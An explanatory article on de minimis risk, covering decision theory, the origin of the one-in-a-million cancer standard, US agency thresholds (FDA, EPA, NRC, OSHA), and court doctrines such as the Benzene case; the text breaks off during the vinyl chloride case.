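# De minimis risk: when is a danger too unlikely to act on?

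## What is a de minimis risk?

A de minimis risk is one so small that a decision maker may ignore it, or a regulator may exempt it from regulation. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex* ("the law does not concern itself with trifles"). ICLR's glossary entry *De minimis non curat lex* explains the maxim as a threshold that matters of little or no value fall below.

Regulators had a practical reason to apply the phrase to dangers to life and health. In *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter in a 1980s National Academies volume, Whipple noted that chemists could by then detect hazardous substances at a few parts per billion or even per trillion. Ten years earlier, nobody would have known that such exposures existed. An agency that must by law regulate a whole class of substances, but lacks the staff to study each one, needs some way to set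 the smallest risks aside.

People also ignore very small risks in everyday decisions. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith (2022) describes cooking one evening, finding an ingredient missing and wondering whether to drive to the shops. He might think about the effort or whether the shops are still open, but probably not about killing someone in a road accident on the way. He knows it could happen, but the chance seems too small to bother with on a short, familiar drive.

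### What a threshold can do

In *Why De Minimis?*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007) defined the idea broadly. A decision procedure contains a de minimis test if the decision maker must at some point determine whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold, and if the choice depends in some way on the answer. The outcome can be one person's death from cancer, a flood above a certain height, or the truth of a scientific model. The threshold doesn't have to be a number, so an official who must be "reasonably certain" that a substance will do no harm is also applying a de minimis test.

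An official can use a test like this by itself, permitting a substance if the probability of harm is below the threshold and banning it otherwise. Adler's examples include food additives that do not cause cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration licenses them so that even a heavy consumer, at the 90th percentile of exposure, typically takes in no more than a hundredth of the dose that showed no ill effect in animals. Toxicologists regard the remaining chance of harm as very small, though nobody can quantify it. They could reduce it further by dividing the dose by 200 or 1,000 instead of 100.

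Other tests work as a screen. The agency leaves risks below the threshold alone and considers what to do about those above it, perhaps by comparing costs and benefits. Under the US Clean Air Act, for instance, the Environmental Protection Agency must consider, but need not adopt, tighter limits on an industry if a carcinogen from its plants adds more than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person.

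A threshold can also exclude an outcome from an analysis that otherwise goes ahead. Engineers who design a levee against the "100-year flood" find the water level that has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any given year, then aim to keep the town dry up to that level, as if no higher flood could come. Building codes often use the 475-year earthquake in the same way. A risk of 1 per cent a year would be very high in cancer regulation, so what counts as "low" varies between fields. Thresholds can exclude scientific models too. An analyst who wants to average over every possible relation between dose and disease would have to consider infinitely many curves, and Adler thinks some cut-off is unavoidable there.

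### Ignoring a risk and accepting it

Someone with a serious illness may take a medicine that is quite likely to have bad side effects because the expected benefit is greater. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, use this kind of case to distinguish acceptable risks from de minimis ones. The patient weighs the side effects before accepting them, whereas a de minimis risk is excluded before deliberation begins, and often before anyone has analysed it.

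Once a patient learns that a medicine does not work, its side effects are no longer acceptable, even though their probability has not changed. A de minimis risk, by contrast, is supposed to be too small to matter with or without a benefit.

In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguished between tolerating a risk and accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. They accept a risk when they take it pretty well as it stands. A negligible risk is one they hardly think about, such as death by lightning, at roughly 1 in 10 million a year, though HSE allowed for "certain simple precautions" even then. HSE put a woman's risk of death from having a child at about 1 in 10,000,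 a thousand times the yearly lightning risk. A woman who wants a child will not usually change her mind on hearing this figure, but that does not mean she considers the risk negligible.

### Probability alone, or probability times harm

Writers disagree about what has to be small for a risk to count as de minimis. Lundgren and Stefánsson report that the philosopher Martin Peterson sets the threshold on probability, however severe the harm, while the risk analyst Joseph Fiksel sets it on the risk's *expected value*, the probability multiplied by the size of the harm.

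Suppose a homeowner faces a 1 in 1,000 chance this year of a fire that would do $50,000 of damage. The expected loss is 0.001 × $50,000, or $50. A factory owner who faces a 1 in a million chance of an explosion that would do $50 million of damage has the same expected loss. A probability threshold of 1 in 100,000 would make the explosion de minimis but not the fire. With a threshold on expected loss, both risks would be de minimis if the threshold were $100, and neither would be if it were $10.

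The word "risk" adds to the confusion because people use it in different senses. Peterson uses it for probability, Lundgren and Stefánsson for probability times severity, and ordinary speakers often for severity. In HSE's example, someone who says "that's risky" as a racehorse heads for a high fence may mean only that a fall would be nasty. Many regulatory thresholds are probabilities of one stated harm, usually death or cancer, so the severity is already fixed.

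Money is a crude measure of harm, so decision theorists use *utility*, a number for how good or bad an outcome is. Suppose the fire would leave the homeowner destitute, and losing $50,000 would be 200,000 times as bad as losing one dollar. The expected harm is then 0.001 × 200,000, or 200 on a scale where losing one dollar counts as 1. An alarm that removed the danger would be worth buying at $150, although the expected loss in money is only $50.

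The general rule is to list the possible outcomes O of an act A, multiply the utility of each by its probability given the act, and add up:

EU(A) = Σ Pr(O | A) × u(O)

The sum is the act's *expected utility*, and according to standard theory a rational person chooses the act for which it is highest. As Smith points out, nothing in the formula lets a small probability drop out. Adler makes the same point by splitting the sum in two. If p is the probability of some disaster, the value of an act is

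p × (expected value if the disaster happens) + (1 − p) × (expected value if it does not)

As p shrinks, the disaster counts for less, but it never suddenly counts for nothing. A de minimis rule that drops the outcome replaces p with zero below some threshold. Under the rule, the factory owner with a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion should pay nothing to prevent it, whether the damage would be $50 million or $50 billion. Adler concludes that a perfect reasoner would have no use for such a rule, though people with limited time and reasoning power might.

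### Per lifetime, per year, per flight hour

A de minimis threshold is hard to interpret unless it specifies a time period. *Risk de minimis*, an entry in IUPAC's glossary for chemists, gives the usual level as a probability below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, but doesn't say over what period. A risk of one in a million per year is about 70 times as large as a risk of one in a million per lifetime.

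Cancer regulators generally state risk per lifetime, and a common convention takes a lifetime as 70 years. A lifetime risk of one in a million, spread evenly over 70 years, is 1 ÷ 70,000,000 per year, or about 1.4 in 100 million. If the yearly probability is p and the years are independent, the exact chance of at least one occurrence in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to n × p only when n × p is far below 1. For the 100-year flood, which has a 1 per cent chance each year, simple multiplication gives 70 per cent over 70 years, but the correct figure is just over 50 per cent.

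Aircraft certifiers measure the risk of a failure per flight hour, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes a method for calculating this "average probability per flight hour". According to the training company Sassofia (2024), an "extremely improbable" failure has an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. If a fatal failure only just meets that limit, a passenger who flies 50 hours a year faces a risk from it of 50 × 1 in a billion, or 5 in 100 million per year. That is about three and a half times the yearly equivalent of the cancer figure. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year faces a risk of 8 in 10 million. Both results cover only one type of failure, and an aircraft can fail in more than one way.

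In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident per 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. That allows each reactor a chance of 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) if the programme has 20 reactors, or 1 in 500,000 if it has 50. By 1992 HSE preferred a limit for each plant, partly because nobody could say how many reactors there would be or what risks future designs would carry. A limit for each plant is easier to apply, but the national risk grows with every new plant.

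Even after conversion to a common unit, two equal risks of death may not be equally bad. HSE estimated that a fatal cancer from radiation typically shortens the victim's life by about 15 years, and a fatal accident by about 35. If only the years lost matter, a cancer death should count about 0.43 times (15/35) as much as an accidental death.

### Whose risk, and on top of what

*Individual risk* is the probability that one specified person dies or falls ill from a source. This probability depends on which person is chosen. HSE remarked that a national average risk of death from hang-gliding would be meaningless, because almost no one hang-glides. US agencies therefore specify the person by exposure, but the clean air rule uses the most exposed person, while the food additive rule uses someone at the 90th percentile of exposure.

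Individual risk also leaves out how many people are exposed. In Whipple's example, if 1,000 people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, 0.001 deaths are expected a year, or one death every thousand years. If the 230 million people then living in the United States all face the same risk, 230 deaths are expected every year. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would treat the two cases alike, which Whipple thought clearly went against common sense.

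Those 230 people would die separately, whereas *societal risk* concerns a single event that kills many people at once. It is expressed as a probability together with a number of deaths. Suppose each person in a town of 10,000 has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of a fatal accident, while a second town of the same size has a one-in-a-million chance per year of an explosion that kills everyone. Individual risk is the same in both towns, and so is the expected number of deaths, at 0.01 a year, but the second town risks losing everyone at once. HSE observed that people take such an event more seriously than the same number of scattered deaths, partly because it also disrupts society and raises questions about who was responsible.

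Regulators also have to specify whether a threshold applies to *added* risk or *total* risk. A State of Oregon fact sheet on toxic air contaminants defines excess cancer risk as the risk above the background rate. Adler illustrates the difference with a man, Jim, whose chance of cancer is 0.01 without exposure to some toxin and 0.0101 with it. Jim's total risk is about 1 in 100 either way, but his added risk is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. A regulator of the toxin would normally compare the added risk with the threshold, and it is a hundred times higher than a threshold of one in a million.

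Risks from different sources add up. Whipple found little comfort in knowing that no single chemical in drinking water carries a cancer risk above 1 in 10 million per year if there are hundreds of such chemicals. Three hundred of them, each at that limit, would add 3 in 100,000 per year, or about 1 in 500 over a 70-year life. In *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, Jeryl Mumpower (1986) expected a threshold to be harmless or useful in most cases, but warned that the risk people actually bear can come to differ greatly from the official level.

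### Counted frequencies and degrees of belief

According to the Society for Risk Analysis glossary (SRA 2020), a definition of probability is meaningful only if it specifies which kind is meant. Two kinds matter for de minimis rules. A *frequency* is a share of cases, such as the share of people with a given exposure who develop cancer. A *degree of belief* is how confident someone is that something is true or will happen. Adler holds that US agencies' numerical tests of individual risk use frequencies: the analyst places a person in a class of similar people and asks how often its members come to harm.

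For rare disasters there may be few or no past cases to count. HSE's table of major events in Great Britain mixes several sorts of estimate. The figures for large fires come from records. The chance of an air crash that kills 500 or more people, about 1 in 1,000 per year, is scaled down from world experience, since Britain had never had a crash of that size. Other entries are expert judgements, which engineers build up from data such as component failure rates. HSE warned of large margins of error in all of them, and added that engineers' habitual caution may make the judgements too high.

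Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that the distinction makes much difference when someone has to make a decision. Even if a rule sets its threshold on an objective frequency, the decision maker has only an estimate of that frequency. Two equal estimates can also deserve different amounts of trust. In their example, strong evidence shows that one coin is fair, while another coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both, but that estimate is much better supported for the fair coin. Some theorists think a cautious person should take this into account, which for a de minimis rule could mean a lower threshold where the evidence is thin, or no threshold at all.

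## Where did the one-in-a-million cancer standard come from?

Many US agencies treat an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as too small to regulate. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) traces the figure to a food scare. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, officials found small amounts of a cancer-causing weedkiller in cranberries. The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare advised Americans not to buy cranberries that year, and the panic nearly ruined the industry.

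The Secretary then asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe, and at what levels. The institute's director asked Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician, for guidelines on how many laboratory animals a safety test needs. In a 1961 paper, Mantel and a colleague, Ray Bryan, pointed out that nobody could answer this without first defining "safe". For the sake of discussion, they defined it as a 1 in 100 million chance of developing cancer, and called a dose that met this standard "virtually safe". When someone later asked Mantel how he chose the figure, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat." The paper was about how to test for safety, and another very small number would have served as well.

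### From one in 100 million to one in a million

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed such a number because of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a carcinogenic hormone that farmers gave to cattle to make them grow faster. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned cancer-causing food additives, but an exception let farmers use a drug like DES if an approved laboratory method found no residue in the meat. A crude enough method would never find any, so the FDA had to decide how sensitive the method must be. According to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, a 1985 magazine article, the agency reasoned that some cancer risks are too small to worry about, and asked for methods that could detect any residue posing a larger risk.

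In its proposal in the Federal Register (1973), the FDA adopted Mantel and Bryan's procedure and gave 1 in 100 million as an example of the risk it might allow. It called the resulting level of exposure "arbitrary but conservative" and added that no experiment could prove absolute safety.

The FDA's final rule of February 1977 set the figure at one in a million. The agency proposed the rule again in March 1979 and defended the change. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* (2026), a private compilation of extracts from the notices, reports that the FDA had found 1 in 100 million "unduly limiting" and of little benefit to public health. The agency thought an acceptable level should not significantly increase people's risk of cancer, but should otherwise be as high as possible, so that farmers and manufacturers could use the products Congress meant to allow. Outsiders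 had suggested figures from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA found it difficult to choose between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and chose one in a million, the more cautious figure.

That is a reason to loosen the original figure, but it gives little reason to choose one in a million in particular, since the FDA nearly chose a risk a hundred times larger. In 1977 the agency had also compared its limit with the average risk of dying in a motor accident, about 1 in 4,000 per year. Over a 70-year lifetime that adds up to roughly 1 in 58, more than 17,000 times the risk it allowed from drug residues.

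Accounts differ on how much public comment influenced the change. The National Research Council's *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* (2004) attributes the change to public comment, and in 1979 the FDA mentioned many comments against the stricter figure. Kelly counted only two comments on the proposed rules, although the agency had specifically asked for views on the one-in-a-million level. These accounts may refer to different rounds of consultation.

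The rule, *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (eCFR, 1987), took its lasting form in December 1987, and a version of it was still in force in August 2026. Gaffney (2012), in *FDA Changes Regulation to Allow Some Carcinogenic Products*, reported that the FDA had redefined two key terms. One of them had meant the concentration in an animal's diet that gave the animal a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer.

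### What officials remembered

By 1991 agencies were applying the one-in-a-million figure to pesticides, groundwater, incinerators and waste sites. Kelly, a toxicologist at a private firm, searched databases for an explanation and found none. She and her colleagues telephoned the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FDA, Greenpeace, two former heads of the EPA and many others. No official at any agency that used the number knew its basis, and someone at a federal agency told the callers, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." One person had assumed that people chose it because it "sounded like such a nice phrase", and others guessed that it came from pesticide law or from the chance of being hit by lightning.

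This was an informal survey of what people remembered, and the FDA's reasons had been in print since 1979. Still, it is odd that so many agencies were enforcing a threshold without knowing its original purpose. Kelly thinks they had also changed its meaning. The FDA used one in a million to mark a risk that was "essentially zero", below which it would look no further. Other regulators treated it as the most risk that anyone should have to accept. She compares this to a traffic authority that can't tell when a car is completely still, so it counts anything under one mile an hour as stationary. It would make no sense for the authority to then use that figure as the motorway speed limit.

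The comparison is good, but the FDA was less careful with the distinction than Kelly suggests. In the 1979 extracts, the agency writes of an "acceptable risk level", which it wanted to be high enough to keep useful drugs on the market.

### How to calculate a risk that small

No practical experiment can detect a risk of one in a million. Even a substance that gives cancer to one rat in 100 will more often than not cause no tumours in a group of 50. Toxicologists therefore feed animals far larger doses than people would ever encounter, look for a large effect, and use it to estimate what a small dose might do.

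The simplest method is *linear extrapolation*, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. Suppose that 20 per cent of rats develop tumours when they eat 10 milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight every day, and that untreated rats develop none. The risk is then 0.02 for each milligram per kilogram, and the dose that carries a one-in-a-million risk is

0.000001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.00005 milligrams per kilogram per day

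This dose is 1/200,000 of what the rats ate. If people respond as rats do, a 70-kilogram person could take in 0.0035 milligrams a day. If all of it came from two litres of drinking water, the water's limit would be 0.00175 milligrams per litre.

Nobody has observed the straight line at doses like these. In its proposed 1996 cancer guidelines, the EPA called such assumptions "default inferences" that bridge gaps in knowledge and data. Other assumptions can give very different answers. Mantel and Bryan assumed that animals differ in how much of a carcinogen they can tolerate, and that the logarithm of the tolerated dose follows a bell curve. To be cautious, they also assumed that each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk only one standard deviation further into the tail of the curve. The table applies both methods to a dose that gives cancer to 10 per cent of the animals.

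| Method | Lifetime risk allowed | Permitted share of the test dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan's curve | 1 in 100 million | about 1/21,000 |
| Mantel and Bryan's curve | 1 in a million | about 1/3,000 |
| Straight line | 1 in a million | 1/100,000 |

On Mantel and Bryan's curve, allowing a hundred times more risk raises the permitted dose only about sevenfold. As the National Research Council records, the FDA later replaced the curve with a straight line. In this example the straight line at one in a million permits less of the substance than Mantel and Bryan's method did at 1 in 100 million, so the new standard is about five times stricter even though the risk figure is a hundred times looser. (The FDA's 1973 version would have differed a little, because the agency planned to estimate the slope of the curve from each experiment.)

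The choice of data matters too. In its decision on DES, published in the Federal Register in 1979, the FDA noted that the manufacturers' witnesses had omitted two dose levels in a mouse study, 6.25 and 12.5 parts per billion, from their calculations.

The last step is to estimate how much of the substance people take in. Test animals usually receive it every day for life, but few people eat turkey kidneys every day. In 1973 the FDA planned to adjust for this, based on the people who eat the most. It also planned to adjust for how often farmers use a drug. If a disease affects at most 10 per cent of animals, no more than 10 per cent of the meat should come from treated ones, so the FDA put a consumer's chance of daily exposure at 0.1. A risk of 1 in 10 million under daily exposure then became 1 in 100 million.

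Analysts generally make the cautious choice at each of these steps, so the result is an upper limit and the true risk may be much lower. The FDA's estimate for the sweetener saccharin was 1,200 cancer deaths a year, by which the agency meant somewhere between zero and 1,200.

### The EPA's range

After a 1987 court decision on its clean air rules, the EPA adopted a two-step test, which it set out in a 1989 rule on benzene emissions. In the first step, it presumes that an added lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for the person most exposed to a source of pollution. In the second step, it adds a margin of safety by trying to bring the risk below 1 in a million for as many people as possible, and here it may consider cost and feasibility.

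Suppose a plant exposes its nearest neighbour to a risk of 3 in 10,000, and 20,000 other people to risks between one in a million and 1 in 10,000. The EPA would normally require the plant to reduce the neighbour's risk whatever the cost. How much the risks to the other 20,000 were reduced would depend partly on the cost. The National Research Council notes that the agency has repeatedly refused to name a single level of risk that may never be exceeded.

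The Cato Institute described House and Senate bills that would have required major polluters to reduce the most exposed person's risk to one in a million, though the Senate bill let plants that could not do this keep operating at one in 10,000. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, Congress instead adopted the milder test described earlier, which only requires the EPA to consider further limits.

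The EPA was still using the benzene approach in the 2020s. In 2016 it had concluded that ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, was a much more potent carcinogen than it had thought. The estimated cancer risk from some plants that had looked acceptable now exceeded 1 in 10,000, even though their emissions had not increased. The EPA tightened its rules for sterilisation plants in 2024, but in July 2025 President Trump gave dozens of plants two more years to comply.

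The EPA's Superfund programme, which cleans up hazardous waste sites, uses a similar range. Its 1986 manual recommended reducing lifetime cancer risk to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The national plan of 1990 raised the lower end to one in a million and made that figure a "point of departure" for discussing each site. Officials may accept risks above 1 in 10,000 in some circumstances. An EPA lawyer who helped draft the plan explained that a single strict figure would have ruled out many possible remedies before anyone could compare them.

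The one-in-a-million standard has more force in pesticide law. Turner (2011) interprets the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 as allowing pesticide residues in raw or processed food to pose a cancer risk of no more than one in a million.

### What regulators did in practice

Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, looked at 132 federal decisions on carcinogens for which someone had estimated the risk beforehand. They used the agencies' upper-limit estimates as given, because officials had those numbers when they decided. They then compared what the agency did with the most exposed person's risk and the number of cancers expected in the whole population.

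Where few cancers were expected in total, agencies always acted on individual lifetime risks above about 4 in 1,000 and never on those below 1 in 10,000. Both thresholds fell as the expected number of cancers rose. For substances that reached the entire US population, agencies never acted on risks below about one in a million. Between the two thresholds, the decision depended mostly on cost. Agencies regulated a substance if doing so cost less than $2 million per life saved, and otherwise left it alone.

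Whipple's point about the number of people exposed helps explain this pattern. If all 330 million Americans bore a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, about 330 would develop cancer from it over 70 years, or fewer than five a year. At 1 in 10,000, there would be 33,000 cases, or about 470 a year. The expected number of cancers influenced the EPA's decision not to regulate radioactive emissions from plants that make elemental phosphorus. The most exposed people faced a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,000, which the agency conceded might have justified a rule on its own. But the agency expected few cancers overall, and it also considered other factors, such as cost.

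Each person who lives next to the plant still faces a risk a thousand times the one-in-a-million threshold, no matter how many other people live nearby.

Travis and colleagues were surprised by how consistent the agencies were. But only six of the decisions they used to draw these lines came before 1980, so the pattern mostly reflects decisions made under the Reagan administration. Before then, they say, regulators generally agreed on one in a million regardless of how many people were exposed. Eight years later, Graham (1995) still found differences among and within agencies over which risks were insignificant. Kelly cites EPA rules for arsenic whose target risks differed by a factor of a million.

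One in a million is also much lower than the risk that usually remains after an agency has acted. According to the National Research Council's summary, a 1988 follow-up by Travis and Hattemer-Frey found that 70 per cent of regulated carcinogens still carried an estimated lifetime risk above one in a million, and 30 per cent carried a risk above 1 in 10,000. The FDA accepted a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from PCBs (industrial chemicals) in fish, partly because fish is good for people. For workers exposed to acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, the legal limit in the 1980s left a risk of 39 in 1,000. The World Health Organization used 1 in 100,000 for drinking water and did not say how it chose the figure.

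### Radiation "below regulatory concern"

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian uses of nuclear material in the United States, tried to set a threshold openly. Its 1990 policy, "Below Regulatory Concern", proposed to exempt practices that exposed people to very little radiation, which could have let slightly radioactive waste go to ordinary landfills. An exempted practice could expose no individual to more than 10 millirem a year, or 1 millirem if the practice was widespread. A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and Americans receive roughly 300 a year from natural sources. The policy also limited the total dose to the population.

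The Commission assumed a risk of about 5 in 10,000 per rem (1,000 millirem). At 10 millirem a year, the risk is therefore 5 in a million per year, or 3.5 in 10,000 over 70 years. The Commission was proposing to leave this risk unregulated, although it is more than three times the top of the EPA's usual range for risks that it regulates. At 1 millirem a year, the lifetime risk is 3.5 in 100,000, which is within the EPA's range but 35 times the FDA's figure for drug residues. According to the National Research Council, Schiager and colleagues had proposed a stricter threshold in 1986, suggesting that a lifetime risk of 7 in a million from radiation was negligible.

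The public strongly opposed the policy, and Congress revoked it in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. The FDA's threshold had attracted far less attention, perhaps because it was introduced as a technical requirement for laboratory methods, while the Commission was telling people that it would stop controlling some radioactive waste.

The calculation behind these radiation figures is under review. Like the EPA's method for chemicals, it assumes that risk falls in a straight line from high doses down to zero, which radiation specialists call the *linear no-threshold model*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to reconsider both this model and the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already within the legal limit. The order set a November 2026 deadline for final regulations. In January 2026 the Department of Energy, which oversees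 radiation safety at its own sites, moved to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule there.

Abandoning the assumption that risk is proportional to dose would change the permitted dose and could also make a de minimis rule unnecessary. Under that assumption, 1 millirem a year causes a few cancers when enough people receive it, and someone has to decide whether those are too few to matter. If radiation instead does no harm below some dose, a regulator could exempt exposures under that level without making that decision.

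## When does US law let an agency ignore a small risk?

Congress could revoke the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy because a US agency has only the powers that statutes give it. Two legal doctrines govern how agencies use those powers on small risks. Under the de minimis doctrine, an agency may exempt something trivial even though the words of the statute cover it. The *significant risk* requirement, which applies mainly to workplace safety, forbids the regulator to act until it finds that a risk is large enough to matter.

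The two doctrines tend to draw lawsuits from different groups. An agency that claims a de minimis exemption wants to do less than the statute seems to require, so environmental and consumer groups sue it. In disputes about significant risk, the agency usually wants to do more, and industry sues.

### The power to exempt trifles

The modern de minimis doctrine comes from *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle* (1979), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules. The case concerned EPA rules for places where the air was already clean. Under the Clean Air Act, a large plant in such a place needed a new review if its owner made a change that increased emissions of any pollutant. Read literally, the Act required a review even for a change that added one kilogram a year.

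In *Alabama Power*, Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that, unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", an agency probably has an implied power to make exemptions "when the burdens of regulation yield a gain of trivial or no value". In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the same court called this "virtually a presumption" in favour of such exemptions. After *Alabama Power*, the EPA set a threshold for each major pollutant. The threshold for sulphur dioxide was 40 tons a year, so a change that adds less does not trigger the review.

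An agency can use the de minimis doctrine to exempt a risk only if the exemption helps carry out the purpose of the statute and the agency shows that the gain from regulating is trivial. Showing that the costs exceed the benefits is not enough. Suppose a rule would save one life a year at a cost of $100 million. An agency might reasonably think the money would be better spent elsewhere, but it could not use the doctrine to avoid making the rule, because saving a life each year is not a trivial gain.

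The D.C. Circuit's *Waterkeeper Alliance v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017) is an example. Two statutes require anyone who releases a large quantity of a hazardous substance to report it. The EPA had set that quantity at 100 pounds a day for ammonia and hydrogen sulphide, which rotting manure gives off. In 2008 it exempted most farms from reporting these gases, because it could not foresee responding to the reports. It estimated that the exemption would save farms more than a million hours of work and $60 million over ten years.

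But commenters on the rule had described situations in which the reports would be useful. When farmers stir a manure pit before pumping it out, the gases can reach toxic levels, and people have died. Local emergency officials added that a caller who reports a foul smell at night rarely knows where it comes from, and a list of known sources would help officials find it. The court concluded the reports had some real benefit and struck down the exemption without asking whether the benefit was worth the cost. Congress exempted farms from one of the two statutes the following year.

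According to Stender's *When the Exemption Becomes the Rule* (2020), courts in most earlier environmental cases had let agencies use the de minimis doctrine unless the statute's wording was too rigid. The farms lost their exemption even though the EPA may have been right that it would seldom respond to a report.

### The duty to find a significant risk

Benzene is an industrial solvent and a component of petrol. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) for benzene in workplace air. Studies later linked benzene to leukaemia in workers who had breathed much higher concentrations. OSHA's policy was to assume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet, so in 1978 it cut the benzene limit to 1 ppm.

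The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. OSHA had good evidence that benzene was dangerous, but very little of it concerned exposures near 10 ppm. In one study of two Ohio plants, seven of 748 workers had died of leukaemia, when researchers expected 1.4 deaths. The researchers first reported that exposures had generally been below 15 ppm. However, five of the seven had worked at a plant where a 1948 report put levels well above 100 ppm.

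A study by Dow Chemical was more relevant. It found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 were expected, and the three who died had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm of benzene. But those three had probably also worked with other possible carcinogens, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures. OSHA said only that it could not rule out benzene as the cause.

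The new limit would have required $266 million of investment, about $200 million in first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that. OSHA estimated that it would have reduced the exposure of 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that, at existing exposures, benzene would kill at most two out of about 30,000 workers every six years. OSHA replied that the data were too poor for such a calculation, but that the benefits of the new limit were "likely" to be "appreciable".

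Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of four justices, thought this was not enough. The statute defined a safety standard as one reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide "safe" employment. Stevens pointed out that people don't call driving or breathing city air unsafe, although both carry some risk. He concluded that a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a *significant* risk. Before lowering the limit, OSHA had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not posed such a risk.

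Stevens also worried about how much power OSHA would otherwise have. Scientists had identified thousands of workplace substances as known or suspected carcinogens, and OSHA's policy would have let it impose very expensive controls on all of them for little or no benefit. OSHA also applied its theory inconsistently. It required no medical examinations for workers exposed to less than 0.5 ppm, although it assumed that some of them were at risk.

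The plurality did not define "significant" with a number. Stevens wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and gave two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2 per cent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and try to reduce it.

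The risks in these examples are closer than they look, because the first is from a single drink and the second is from regular exposure. Someone who has eight drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 204,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk is about 2 in 10,000, which is a fifth of the risk from the vapour and 200 times the FDA's one-in-a-million figure for drug residues.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the statute contained no significant risk requirement. Congress had told OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee" would suffer material harm to health. If OSHA must first prove that a risk is significant, workers have to keep breathing a substance when the data are insufficient to measure its risk. Marshall thought Congress had meant to protect workers from that uncertainty.

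The objection is serious, although Stevens tried to meet it by letting OSHA rely on imperfect science and err on the side of protection. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the rule because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic policy choice to OSHA. So only four justices endorsed the significant risk requirement, but OSHA and the courts have followed it ever since. The plurality did not decide whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits, and the Supreme Court ruled in a 1981 case about cotton dust that it need not.

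In 1987 OSHA made the estimate it had said was impossible. It calculated that 45 years of exposure to 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that 1 ppm would cause about 10. It again set the limit at 1 ppm. The industry witness's figure is equivalent to roughly 1 death per 2,000 workers over 45 years, nearly 200 times lower than OSHA's estimate for 10 ppm, partly because many workers breathed much less benzene than the old limit allowed.

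OSHA has since used Stevens's figure of 1 in 1,000, over a 45-year working life, as a guide to when a risk is clearly significant, but it has not said that every smaller risk is insignificant. The highest lifetime risk that the EPA normally presumes acceptable for a factory's neighbours is 1 in 10,000. That is a tenth of OSHA's figure and a hundredth of the risk that remains at 1 ppm, which is about 1 in 100.

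### "Safe" and "free of risk"

In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the D.C. Circuit applied the Supreme Court's reading of "safe" to air pollution. The Clean Air Act told the EPA to limit hazardous pollutants enough to provide an "ample margin of safety" for public health. Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, causes cancer, and nobody could identify a harmless dose. The council, an environmental group, argued that the EPA therefore had to ban all vinyl chloride emissions.

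The EPA had estimated that zero limits on such pollutants would end steelmaking, oil refining, and coal-fired and nuclear power. Judge Robert Bork, writing for the court, could not believe that Congress had intended this without any member mentioning it. He wrote that something can be safe without being free of risk.

He also rejected the EPA's approach. The agency had required the best available pollution controls, which it expected to cut emissions by 95 per cent, without saying whether the remaining emissions would be safe. Its lawyer told the court that the EPA could set a limit of 99 ppm for a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 ppm if any lower limit would cost far too much.

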